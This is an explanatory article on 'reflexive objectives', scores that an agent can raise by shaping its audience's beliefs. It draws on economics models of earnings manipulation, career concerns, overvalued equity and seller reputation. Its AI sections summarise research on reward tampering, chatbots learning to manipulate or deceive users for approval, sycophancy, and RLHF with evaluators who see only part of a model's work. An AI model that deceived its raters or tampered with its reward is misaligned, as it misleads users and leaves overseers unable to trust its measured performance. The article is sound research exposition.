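# Reflexive Objectives: When an Optimizing Agent Can Move Its Own Measured Score

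## What a reflexive objective is

A reflexive objective is a goal whose measured score depends on what other people believe about the agent pursuing it, when that agent can also change those beliefs. A company's share price is an example. It rises when investors come to expect higher earnings, and the company's managers supply much of what investors hear about it. Star ratings, vote counts, popularity charts and the thumbs-up that users give a chatbot's answers work in a similar way. Whoever set up the score usually wanted it to track something else, such as earnings, product quality or correct answers.

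That something else is the *underlying value*. The *audience* is the investors, buyers, raters, users or models whose beliefs set the *score*, the number that determines the agent's reward. Normally, buyers think more of a better product and rate it higher. An agent can raise its score by improving the product or by using *influence*, which is any action that raises the score through the audience's beliefs without raising underlying value. Influence need not involve a lie. A true but selective press release counts, and so does asking only happy customers for reviews.

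### A small example

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort. A unit of work adds 1 to underlying value and 0.6 to the score. A unit of influence adds 0.8 to the score and nothing to value. Putting all 10 units into work gives a score of 6 and a value of 10, while putting them all into influence gives a score of 8 and a value of 0. If the agent is rewarded only for its score, it puts everything into influence.

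Someone who checked this score before any agent discovered influence would have found it an excellent guide to value, since each extra unit of value added exactly 0.6 to the score. After that discovery, the relationship reverses. An agent that uses all its effort scores 8 minus 0.2 for each unit of work, so the agents that deliver least score highest.

The result depends on how much a unit of each activity adds to the score. If a unit of influence added only 0.5, the agent would only work, even though influence would still be possible and unpoliced. The all-or-nothing outcome also depends on constant returns. Suppose instead that influence has diminishing returns, so that *m* units of it add 0.8*m* − 0.05*m*² to the score. At two units, the gain from a little more influence falls to 0.6, the return on work, so the agent stops adding influence there, with a score of 6.2 and a value of 8. We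 can therefore infer very little about a real score just from knowing that the agent can influence the audience. We also need to know how much a unit of influence adds compared with a unit of work, and how quickly that gain shrinks.

### Ordinary proxies and tampering

Many scores go wrong even when nobody's opinion has changed. A call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls. The count is accurate, but it leaves out whether the callers got help. *Performance Measure Congruity* traces this problem to what Kerr in 1975 called "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", and to later economic models in which a worker divides effort among several tasks.

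With a reflexive objective, people's judgments determine how the facts translate into a score, and the agent can influence those judgments. A badly placed thermometer can also mislead, but the rule that links the facts to its reading stays fixed, so a designer who finds the gap can add a second instrument. Asking the audience more questions helps less than a designer might hope, because the answers come from the same people the agent has been influencing.

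Even a price that nobody manipulates can be the wrong target. Eric Drexler, who writes on nanotechnology and AI, has pointed out that share value differs from benefit to shareholders. A company may raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, by locking in and then exploiting customers who include some of its shareholders, or by ruining a competitor. If an investor owns shares in both companies and gains 5 on the winner but loses 8 on the competitor, they are worse off by 3, though both prices are accurate. The problem is the choice of underlying value, so it would remain even if nobody could influence the price.

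An agent could also change the recorded number without influencing the audience, for instance by breaking into the ratings database. AI safety researchers call this reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and they don't include merely "gaming" a reward function. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to maximise its score directly.

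The boundary is less settled than that example suggests. Everitt and colleagues also consider the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. They count this, if true, as tampering, which makes sense only if the users are part of the reward process. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, use the milder term "feedback gaming" for chatbots that learn to manipulate or deceive users for a thumbs-up. A workable test is whether an honest record of the audience's opinion would still show the high score, as it would after successful influence but not after a break-in.

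The difference matters for prevention. *REALab* (2020), which presents a framework for testing tampering experimentally, compares two ways an agent could raise its rating. The agent could replace the rating mechanism with one that always returns the maximum, or it could nudge a user's average rating by directing the user's attention. Replacing the mechanism has a bigger and more lasting effect, but a designer may find it easier to block in advance. An engineer can lock a database but can't shut raters off from the agent's influence in the same way, because raters who ignored everything the agent did could not rate it.

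### When the score changes the value

A score can also change the value it measures. A restaurant with a high rating gets more customers, and the takings can pay for a better cook. Keynes describes the financial version in a footnote to *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). A company whose shares are priced very high can sell new ones on favourable terms, which has the same effect as borrowing at a low rate of interest. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, the investor George Soros (2014) similarly notes that when a company's shares are overpriced, selling new ones can raise the amount it earns on each share, at least temporarily.

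Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns 100 dollars a year. Investors want a return of 10 percent, so a share that earns 1 dollar should cost 10. The managers persuade investors that a share is worth 20 dollars, and the price rises to 20. The company then sells 50 new shares for 1,000 dollars and invests the money at 10 percent. It now earns 200 dollars a year on 150 shares, or 1.33 dollars a share. At 10 dollars a share, it would have had to sell 100 shares to raise the same sum, and earnings per share would have stayed at 1 dollar. At the 10 percent return investors want, a share is now worth 13.33 dollars, so the managers' claim of 20 is still false but closer to the truth than when they made it.

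In this case the old shareholders gain exactly what the new shareholders lose. The two amounts can differ when a company could not have raised the money without the high price, because it may build something useful with that money.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In Merton's parable, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, since predictions about its return do not affect its orbit. He adds that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. Anyone who audits a reflexive objective afterwards faces the same difficulty, because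 a company that deserved its high price from the start and one that came to deserve it later can end up with similar accounts.

A public forecast can be correct even when it influences the outcome it predicts. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices and Herbert Simon for election forecasts, both in 1954, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in *Performative Prediction*. Let the forecast be a number *x* between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*x*), also between 0 and 1, be the outcome that follows once people have heard it. If *R* is continuous, at least one forecast comes true, meaning that *R*(*x*) = *x*, because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal on which outcome and forecast are equal.

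The theorem allows more than one such forecast. In Merton's bank, "nobody will panic" and "everybody will panic" each come true if the depositors believe them. A bank president who can decide which forecast the depositors believe is therefore choosing the outcome, and the forecast will be correct either way.

This is why falsehood is a poor test for influence. The action's direct effect is what counts. Talking up a share price adds nothing to earnings at the time, and any value it adds later comes through the score. Some beliefs also make themselves false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a forecast of light traffic on a road sends drivers there and fills it. Merton called this kind of belief a "suicidal prophecy". A café's reputation for being quiet may likewise attract enough customers to make it noisy.

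### Where the idea comes from, and what people call it

Keynes gave the best-known example of a score made of beliefs. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice wins. A sensible competitor sets aside both his own taste and the others' taste, and tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes thought the stock market worked the same way. It makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will price it at 20 in three months.

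Keynes, however, was explaining how the audience votes, and the photographs in his competition cannot campaign. If the contestants could campaign and did, winning would be a reflexive objective. Merton's parable also lacks an agent that tries to influence its own score, since nobody in it spreads the rumour for gain.

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when a measure is used as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central banking blog. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had the most stable relation to national income in the past. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most dramatically for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data is likely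 to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a passing remark based on limited observation. The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, from 1997.

Goodhart's law is much broader than reflexive objectives, because it covers the call centre as well as the share price. But one of Goodhart's remarks closely fits the reflexive case, where an audience can have its own reasons for not countering an agent's influence. He notes that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may not intervene when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

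Soros's account is the closest to this subject, and the word "reflexive" is his. In his account, people think both to understand the world (the cognitive function) and to change it to their advantage (the manipulative function). When both functions operate at once, facts are no longer an independent check on beliefs. Whether "It is raining" is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but saying "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's response may then change the speaker's. Soros argues from this that market prices affect the earnings they are supposed to reflect.

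Soros claims that his theory explains and predicts financial crises better than the efficient market hypothesis does. To support the claim about prediction, he relies heavily on his own record as an investor, which is weak evidence for a general theory, though the loop itself does not depend on it. He does not claim to have discovered the loop, and he credits Keynes, Merton and Popper, among others. *Reflexivity unpacked* breaks his theory into parts that other literatures had already studied, including self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty. A reflexive objective is narrower than Soros's reflexivity because it requires a particular agent, a score and a reward.

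"Reflexive objective" is not an established term, so the relevant literature appears under other names. Economists write about manipulation, window dressing, influence costs, earnings management and signal jamming. The meaning of "signal jamming" has changed over time. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied it to a firm that obscures what a new competitor can learn about the competitor's own prospects, whereas later models apply it to agents who distort signals about themselves. In sociology, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) identifies Merton's idea in Popper's "Oedipus effect", "bootstrapped induction" and "Barnesian performativity". The last term comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), he distinguished between models that people merely use, models that change behaviour,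 and models that make the world resemble them.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the term "performativity" for any causal effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts, whether or not anyone benefits. They use "steering" for improving a result by changing the people or data being measured. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), older standards of forecasting ignored this possibility. In AI safety, the closest terms are reward hacking, feedback gaming and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

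### What each kind of evidence can show

With a formal model, an economist can prove that influence benefits the agent under stated assumptions, and can find the assumption under which it would stop doing so. The real-world numbers, the 0.6 and the 0.8, have to come from outside the model. Some formal tools are more limited. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of which quantities can affect which, and point out that such a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists.

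Surveys of executives can reveal motives, which company accounts do not, but they depend on respondents being candid about conduct that may embarrass them. Accounts cover far more firms, and a suspicious pattern across thousands of them can be good evidence that some managers are shading their figures, but it does not show which ones. A court file from an enforcement case may set out in detail who did what and why, but it exists only because someone got caught, so the number of cases is a poor estimate of how common the conduct is.

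Rating data can reveal scores that rise while quality stays the same, but only if there is a measure of quality that the ratings have not affected. Such a measure is hard to find because scores feed back into value. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. A researcher who gives a false head start to randomly chosen songs or posts knows that they were no better to begin with, and can attribute later differences to the head start. However, these experiments often use an artificial setting or cover only a short time.

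Researchers have unusual control in experiments with AI agents because they write the reward and can read every message. But the audience is often artificial. Language models played the users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, so the results are good evidence of what training on approval can produce, but not of how often this would happen with real users. Deployed systems have real audiences, but outsiders usually can't compare the same system under different rewards. Often only the company that runs the system can do that.

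## Economic models of an agent that works on its own price or reputation

In signal jamming, an agent distorts a signal about itself even though its audience expects the distortion and allows for it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) models this with managers who inflate their companies' earnings. Investors expect the inflation and discount the figures correctly, but the managers go on inflating them, at real cost to the companies.

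### Stein's model of hidden borrowing

A company's natural earnings (its earnings before any manipulation) have two parts. The permanent part carries over from year to year and shifts a little at random, as when a company slowly wins loyal customers. The transitory part lasts one year, like the cost of a storm that shuts a factory for a week. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two parts separately.

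The manager can raise this year's earnings by an amount *b* at the expense of next year's, which Stein calls borrowing. The manager might cut the staff who look after clients, or charge prices that bring in money now but lose market share later. Next year the company earns *c*(*b*) less. The manager gives up the least profitable projects first, so the first dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings by 1 + *r* dollars, where *r* is the return that investors require, and each further dollar reduces them by more. Investors cannot see *b*, because the accounts mix this kind of spending with ordinary costs. The model does not cover cuts that investors could see, such as a cancelled factory.

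Investors value the company at the discounted sum of its expected future earnings. To forecast those earnings, they give this year's earnings a weight α₀ and spread the rest over earlier years. If *k* is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones, then α₀ = √(*k*²/4 + *k*) − *k*/2. This weight rises from near 0 when shocks are mostly transitory to near 1 when they are mostly permanent.

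The company pays out all its earnings as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein suggests several interpretations of π, including the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to sell, and the company's need to issue new shares.

Suppose the manager owns all the shares at the start of the year and borrows one more dollar. The dividend rises by 1. Investors see an extra dollar of earnings and raise their forecast for every future year by α₀, which adds α₀/*r* to the price, so the manager gains πα₀/*r* on the shares they sell. Next year's earnings fall by *c*′(*b*), the cost of the last dollar borrowed. The manager bears that loss only on the shares they kept, and in today's money it comes to (1 − π)*c*′(*b*)/(1 + *r*). Borrowing stops when the gains equal the loss:

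*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/*r*]

If *r* = 0.10, π = 0.05 and the variances are equal, α₀ is about 0.618. The first bracket is 1.158 and the second is 1.309, so *c*′(*b*) is about 1.52. The manager therefore rejects any hidden investment that returns less than about 52 percent, although the right cut-off is 10 percent.

It may seem odd that selling a twentieth of the shares has such a large effect. The reason is that investors project the surprise into every future year, so one extra dollar of earnings adds 6.18 dollars to the price, and 5 percent of that is 31 cents. With the other numbers unchanged, the cut-off rises quickly with the fraction sold:

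| Fraction of shares sold (π) | Return below which the manager rejects a hidden investment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.10 | 98% |

How much a company loses depends on how many hidden projects it has with returns between 10 and 52 percent. The formula does not specify that number, so these cut-offs are not estimates of the loss.

### Why the waste survives investors who allow for it

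Suppose natural earnings average 100 and *c*(*b*) = 1.1*b* + 0.02*b*². Each year the manager borrows about 10.4 and gives up 13.6 for the previous year's borrowing. Reported earnings therefore average 96.8, less than the 100 an honest company would report. Investors can work this out, so they avoid overpaying by pricing the company at 968 instead of 1,000.

Suppose the manager stops borrowing for one year. Reported earnings drop by 10.4. Investors still assume the usual borrowing, so they take the drop as bad news about the business and cut their forecast by 6.4 a year, which lowers the price by 64. The manager loses 10.4 in dividends and 3.2 on the shares they sell. Next year's higher earnings are worth 11.7 on the shares they keep, so not borrowing costs them 1.9 overall. An owner who sold nothing would have gained 2.0.

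Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer a world in which managers never borrow and investors never discount, but in that world a manager could gain by borrowing.

This requires a hidden action and a manager who cares about the price before the action's consequences show, but it does not require naive investors. Most of the manager's incentive comes from investors sensibly using the information in earnings. If they ignored current earnings, the cut-off in the example would fall from 52 percent to about 16 percent.

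Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who wrote in 1986 that managers are short-sighted when they own too little of their company's stock. In Stein's model, concern for the current price makes managers more short-sighted. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the model's result depends on when managers sell their stock, and a manager who owns a lot and never sells has a π of 0.

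Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and inferred that managers have no reason to cut investment. Stein replies that if managers accept only projects that return more than 52 percent, announcing one is very good news, so the price should rise even though managers are investing too little. Jensen's other example was the high share prices of young companies that invest heavily and lose money. Investors learn little from such a company's current earnings. If its transitory variance is 100 times its permanent variance, α₀ is about 0.095 and the cut-off is only 21 percent, so an investor cannot generalise from biotech start-ups to mature manufacturers.

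Stein offers one suggestive case, that of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. At first, those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's income statement. After a change in accounting standards in 1985 added them, the subsidiary's investments fell from 9.7 million dollars in 1984 to 4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. This fits the model, but it is only one company, and Analog reported the new expenses on a separate line, where investors could have allowed for them.

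### Career concerns: the same force producing useful work

The formula for α₀ comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, who applied the same reasoning to a worker's reputation in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first published in 1982). Economists call the worker's motive a career concern. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) uses a two-period version. A worker's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the worker, knows the talent. The first wage is fixed, and the second equals the talent employers infer from the first period's output.

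Employers subtract the effort they expect from output and attribute part of the remaining surprise to talent. If talent and luck have equal variances, that part is one half, so an extra unit of effort raises the next wage by 0.5. If effort *a* costs the worker *a*²/2, they choose an effort of 0.5. The efficient level is 1, and a worker on a fixed wage with no career ahead would choose 0. Employers expect the effort of 0.5, so their estimates of talent are right on average. Like Stein's manager, the worker jams the signal with a hidden action, which in this case is work.

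Whether an agent's wish to impress an audience leads to waste depends on whether the action that impresses the audience also adds value. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely the worker's gain from reputation matches the firm's financial gain. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.

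Career incentives can also fade as employers learn about a worker. In this example, after eight years of output, employers give the ninth year a weight of only 0.1, so a worker with one more wage to earn would choose an effort of 0.1. In Stein's model, the permanent part of earnings keeps shifting, so investors never finish learning and the pressure on a listed company persists.

Yildirim studies what happens when employers also see the output of colleagues with similar talent. A colleague's strong output raises employers' estimate of the worker's talent, because it suggests that the group is talented. But seeing colleagues' output also leads employers to rely less on the worker's own. If the talents of two workers have a correlation of 0.8, full disclosure of both outputs reduces the weight on a worker's own output from 0.5 to about 0.40, which reduces effort. More information can therefore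 weaken workers' incentives even when employers are rational. Yildirim finds that managers prefer to keep each worker's rating confidential while workers prefer to have all ratings public, because average pay is the same either way and public ratings lead to less effort.

In these models, employers' expectations shift the estimate of talent by a constant, so they don't change the worker's incentive to exert effort. This result depends on the assumption that effort simply adds to output. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) drops that assumption and lets effort change how much performance reveals about ability. If employers expect a worker to shirk, they may learn little from the results, so the worker has little reason to work hard. As in Merton's bank, more than one expectation can be self-fulfilling, even when everyone is rational. A bonus that works when employers expect high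 effort may fail when they expect shirking.

### Measuring one part more precisely

In Stein's model, better accounts can make signal jamming worse. Suppose accountants learn to filter out one-off items and cut the transitory variance to a quarter of its previous level. Then α₀ rises from 0.62 to 0.83, and the manager's cut-off rises from 52 to 64 percent. Investors rightly give more weight to a more accurate figure, so the manager gains more by inflating it. Better accounts would help only if they revealed the borrowing itself.

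Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016), in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, model a similar effect. A manager can credibly disclose hard information, such as earnings, but not soft information, such as customer loyalty or staff quality. A company is good or bad with equal probability, and a bad one always has low earnings. A good company can put a fraction λ of its new capital into something intangible. This raises its long-run value in proportion to λ but also creates a λ² chance of low earnings. Investors who see low earnings cannot tell a bad company from a good one that is investing.

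Precision in this model is the probability that investors learn the true earnings. Suppose the manager cares equally about the share price and long-run value, a good company is worth 4 more than a bad one before it invests, and full investment adds another 1. In the solution of Edmans and colleagues, the manager then invests all the capital at any precision up to 0.4, but only 37 percent of it at a precision of 0.7 and 25 percent at 1.

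The manager would invest fully if long-run value were measured perfectly, or if nothing were disclosed. The manager underinvests because investors see a good measure of earnings and no measure of the rest of the firm's long-run value. This is the same problem as in the call centre, except that nobody has chosen to reward earnings. The reward arises because rational investors draw correct conclusions from what they can see.

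Secrecy also makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, because an investor who may have to sell in a hurry fears trading against someone better informed and asks for a larger stake in return for the same money. Edmans and colleagues find that companies with weak investment opportunities should disclose precisely because they have little to lose, and companies with very strong ones should do so because they will invest anyway. Only companies in between benefit from vagueness. But a manager may be unable to keep a promise to be vague. Managers want to publish the figures after a good year, so investors come to treat a manager's silence as bad news, and everyone ends up disclosing.

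### Defending a price that is already too high

In the models so far, investors are right about the company on average. Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, instead considered a company whose share price is well above any value it can deliver. Jensen's views had changed by then. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) describes him as paying increasing attention to behavioural factors and market inefficiencies, "prodded by empirical observation".

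Jensen argues that an overvalued company, by definition, cannot produce the results that would justify its share price, except by luck. Its managers can admit this and let the price fall, or they can try to look as if they are meeting expectations. A board is unlikely to welcome a chief executive who proposes to lower the share price, and may look for one who promises to support it. So managers use their overvalued shares to buy other companies, spend on risky projects that look like growth, and in some cases turn to fraud. These actions use up the real value the company had.

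Jensen guessed that Enron, the energy company, was worth about 30 billion dollars when its market value peaked at 70 billion. The other 40 billion was going to disappear anyway, but in defending it the managers destroyed the 30 billion as well. Using his figures, suppose such a defence keeps the price at 70 for a while but destroys 10 of real value, and a manager sells a fraction *s* of their shares before the truth comes out. They receive 70*s* + 20(1 − *s*), compared with 30 if they had been honest at once. The manager gains from the defence if they can sell more than a fifth of their shares in time. Even if it destroys the whole company, they gain if they can sell more than about 43 percent.

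This also shows why paying managers in shares doesn't solve the problem. Jensen compared it to "throwing gasoline on a fire". Takeovers don't help either, since nobody can make money by buying an overvalued company and bringing its price down to its true value.

Jensen relied largely on acquisitions for evidence. He cites Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, who found that acquiring companies lost 240 billion dollars of market value around the announcement of their deals between 1998 and 2001, compared with 4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. The companies with the largest losses had unusually high valuations and paid mostly in shares. The 240 billion overstates the harm because, as Jensen insists, a fall in price when investors recognise an overvaluation is not destroyed value. A better figure is the 134 billion that remains after subtracting the sellers' gains, though this too may include some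 correction of the buyers' prices.

Jensen says his analysis does not depend on whether markets are efficient. This is right for a single company, because its managers can know that its price is too high when rational investors, who have less information, do not. Those investors would know that some fast-growing companies are faking their growth, but not which ones, so they would pay a little less for all of them. The argument is weaker for a whole sector, and Jensen himself attributes the boom of the late 1990s partly to large numbers of naive investors.

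### Prices that depart from value when every trader reasons correctly

Prices can also be wrong in a predictable direction without any mistake in reasoning. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) describes a market with informed traders, who each have a private hint about a company and can buy only up to a limit, and noise traders, who buy random amounts for reasons unrelated to the company. The price must be one at which some informed trader, the marginal one, is just willing to buy. When demand is high, the marginal trader has an optimistic hint. This trader also sees the high price and correctly treats it as further good news, so the price reflects the same news twice.

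For example, suppose the company's prospects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the private hint and the information in the price each have an error variance of 1. If the price reveals a signal of 3, an outsider should expect prospects of 1.5, but the marginal trader expects 2. If the signal is −3, the two estimates are −1.5 and −2. The price overreacts to both good and bad news, and the errors cancel on average if gains and losses are symmetric.

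They do not cancel for a company with mostly upside risk. Its average price is higher than its average dividends, so current owners who plan to sell can profit from the gap. They invest too much, sometimes in projects that lose money on average, because a bigger project increases the overvaluation. Owners of companies with mainly downside risk invest too little. If the owners kept all their shares, the distortion would disappear.

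*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, adds workers and the option to close the company. The first owners invest, then sell to new owners, who hire the workers. If no buyer will pay a positive price, the first owners shut the company down. Suppose the company would bring in revenue of 100 and pay wages of 70. After bad news, the marginal trader overreacts and expects revenue of only 65, but still expects wages of 70. The company then appears to have negative value, and its owners close a business that would have earned 30.

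Both groups of owners could gain if the new owners promised in advance to hire fewer people after bad news, since that would keep the price above zero. The promise isn't credible, because once the new owners have the company, they do better by hiring the efficient number. Hellwig proves that almost any gap between price and value creates some conflict of this kind between successive owners. As wages approach all of revenue, even a small gap can distort investment by an arbitrarily large amount. This result concerns an extreme case, and the paper does not show that real distortions are large.

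When many companies distort their investment to raise their own share prices, total dividends can fall, lowering share prices in general. Giving the first owners more control over later decisions helps the single company in Hellwig's model, but it can make the whole economy worse off.

Hellwig mistakenly groups Stein's 1989 paper with explanations based on psychological bias, but Stein's investors are as rational as Hellwig's. The models differ in that Stein's investors price the firm correctly despite what the manager hides, whereas Hellwig's price is wrong even though the owners hide nothing. Hellwig's result requires some traders who buy regardless of price, and limits that stop the others from correcting the price, but it doesn't require anyone to reason badly.

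### Reputation as a stock that a seller can spend

A share price comes from people's forecasts, but a trust score on a marketplace usually comes from a fixed formula applied to past conduct. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) treats such a score as a stock of credibility. In its example, a seller of refurbished phones knows which ones are bad and can either admit it and lose the sale, or lie. An honest admission raises the score, a detected lie lowers it, and an undetected lie leaves it unchanged. If the seller lies about a fraction *u* of the bad phones and a fraction γ of those lies are detected, the score settles at (1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + γ*u*), which is higher than the true honesty rate of 1 − *u*.

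In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main example, 30 percent of phones are good, detection catches 30 percent of lies, and the typical buyer loses as much from a bad phone as they gain from a good one. The seller does best by lying about half the bad phones, and the score settles at 77 percent instead of the accurate 50 percent. Out of 100 phones, the seller describes 65 as good. Buyers who take the score at face value buy 65 percent of those, or about 42 phones, compared with the 30 an honest seller would sell. Buyers who know the detection rate can work back from 77 to 50, and they buy only 46 percent of the 65 phones, or 30. The 41 percent gain comes entirely from buyers who fail to allow for undetected lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume this failure and don't try to explain it.

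Better detection shrinks the gain even if buyers stay naive. By the same formulas, a seller facing a 90 percent detection rate would lie about 37 percent of the bad phones and sell only about 3 percent more than an honest seller.

Profiting from managing the score requires naive buyers, but lying does not always require them. If the typical buyer gains twice as much from a good phone as they lose on a bad one, a seller who lies about every bad phone still sells to 46 percent of buyers. These buyers know that the description is worthless, but they buy because the chance of getting a good phone is worth the risk.

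Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when a seller's score adjusts slowly, repeatedly building up a high score and then lying until it falls earns no more than holding the score at the best single level. Over a full cycle, what the seller gains by lying is cancelled by what it gives up to rebuild its credibility. The result assumes that switching between honesty and lying is free and that demand is steady. In their simulations, swings in the score do earn more when switching has a cost, and cycles earn more when demand is seasonal, since the seller can save credibility for the busy months. Other models, in which fully rational buyers see only a limited record, also produce cycles. A seller who is about to leave the marketplace never has to rebuild its score, so a final run of lies can be profitable.

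## Machine-learning models of agents that influence their evaluators

A machine-learning system can end up influencing its audience without planning to, unlike Stein's manager, who knows how investors react to earnings and plans accordingly. The system's developers repeatedly adjust it to raise a score, and if influencing people raises the score, they may unintentionally train the system to do so. Researchers have modelled this in four main ways, which differ in what the system can change.

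### Learning and steering

Standard machine learning assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data. Performative prediction is the study of cases where they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write *D*(θ) for the data that result when a firm deploys a model with settings θ, and Risk(θ, *D*) for that model's average error on data *D*. The firm ends up with the performative risk, Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), which is the model's error on the data it has helped to create. If the firm currently uses a model with settings φ, the performative risk of θ splits into two parts:

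Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

Learning reduces Risk(θ, *D*(φ)), the error on today's data. Steering reduces the term in brackets, which is the change in error that comes from moving people.

Suppose a video site predicts the probability θ that a visitor will watch a video. It displays the video more prominently when θ is high, so the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ. The site's error is the average squared difference between θ and the outcome, which is 1 if the visitor watches and 0 if not. If the site predicts 0.6, 60 percent of visitors watch, and the error is 0.24. If it predicts 1, 80 percent watch, and the error is 0.20. On data collected when the site predicted 0.6, a prediction of 1 would have had an error of 0.40, so the prediction's effect on visitors lowers its error by 0.20. The prediction of 1 is 20 percentage points too high, but it scores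 better than 0.6 because it makes visitors more predictable.

A site that only retrains on its latest data would not find this. If it starts by predicting 0.3, 45 percent of visitors watch, so it next predicts 0.45, then 0.525, and so on towards 0.6. It stays there because 0.6 is the best prediction for the data that 0.6 produces. A model with this property is *performatively stable*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a firm collects there never count against its model, even if another model would do better.

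Retraining does not always converge. Let ε be the maximum shift in the data per unit change in the settings, γ the minimum curvature of the error as a function of the settings, and β the maximum rate at which the slope of the error changes with the data. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, which is one half for the video site. To steer deliberately, a firm has to compare models by their results after deployment, for instance by trying several on live users.

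*Performative power* is the largest average change in participants' data that any of a firm's available actions could cause. If the video site currently predicts 0.6 and we measure the change in the probability of watching, its power is 0.3, because predicting 0 would cut viewing from 60 to 30 percent. Under some regularity conditions, a firm's possible gain from steering is at most a constant times its power, so a firm with no power can improve only by learning. The gain may be much smaller than the power, as in this example, where steering reduces the error by only 0.04.

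An investigator can find a lower limit on a firm's power by measuring the effect of any one of its actions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch this for Google and a price-comparison site. Suppose 80 percent of the site's visits come from Google Search, and 70 percent of those come while the site is among the top two results. In online experiments, consistently ranking a top result lower could divert 66 percent of its clicks, and they reduce this figure by a fifth to be cautious. Google could then move about 30 percent of the site's traffic. In a simple model of competition, a firm has no power if even one other firm offers an interchangeable service.

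Steering is broader than influence on a reflexive objective, because the site's visitors need not have any opinion of the site. Steering can also make accuracy a misleading score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict death. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. Other models predict which patients will soon return to hospital, and staff can prevent the return by following up. Scoring these models only on accuracy rewards the one that contributed to a death and penalizes the one that kept a patient well.

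Most of this theory assumed that a firm can see how its whole population responds. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what a firm can infer from a sample. For example, a navigation company might test a new model on drivers in San Francisco before launching it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. When they apply one of these limits to German records of job seekers, it rises as predictions send more people to job training, so test data provide a weaker guarantee when predictions change people more.

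### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two outputs from a model. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then train the original model to score well on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what the model did, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest.

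Let *G* be the true value of a sequence of events. The evaluator sees some evidence, considers which sequences could have produced it, and averages their values, weighted by how likely each seems. Call this average *G*obs. The evaluator usually prefers the output with the higher *G*obs, more reliably when the difference is large. If a given sequence always produces the same evidence, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers *G*obs instead of *G*. Training then favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest observed score, which is its average *G*obs, even if another policy has a higher true score, which is its average *G*.

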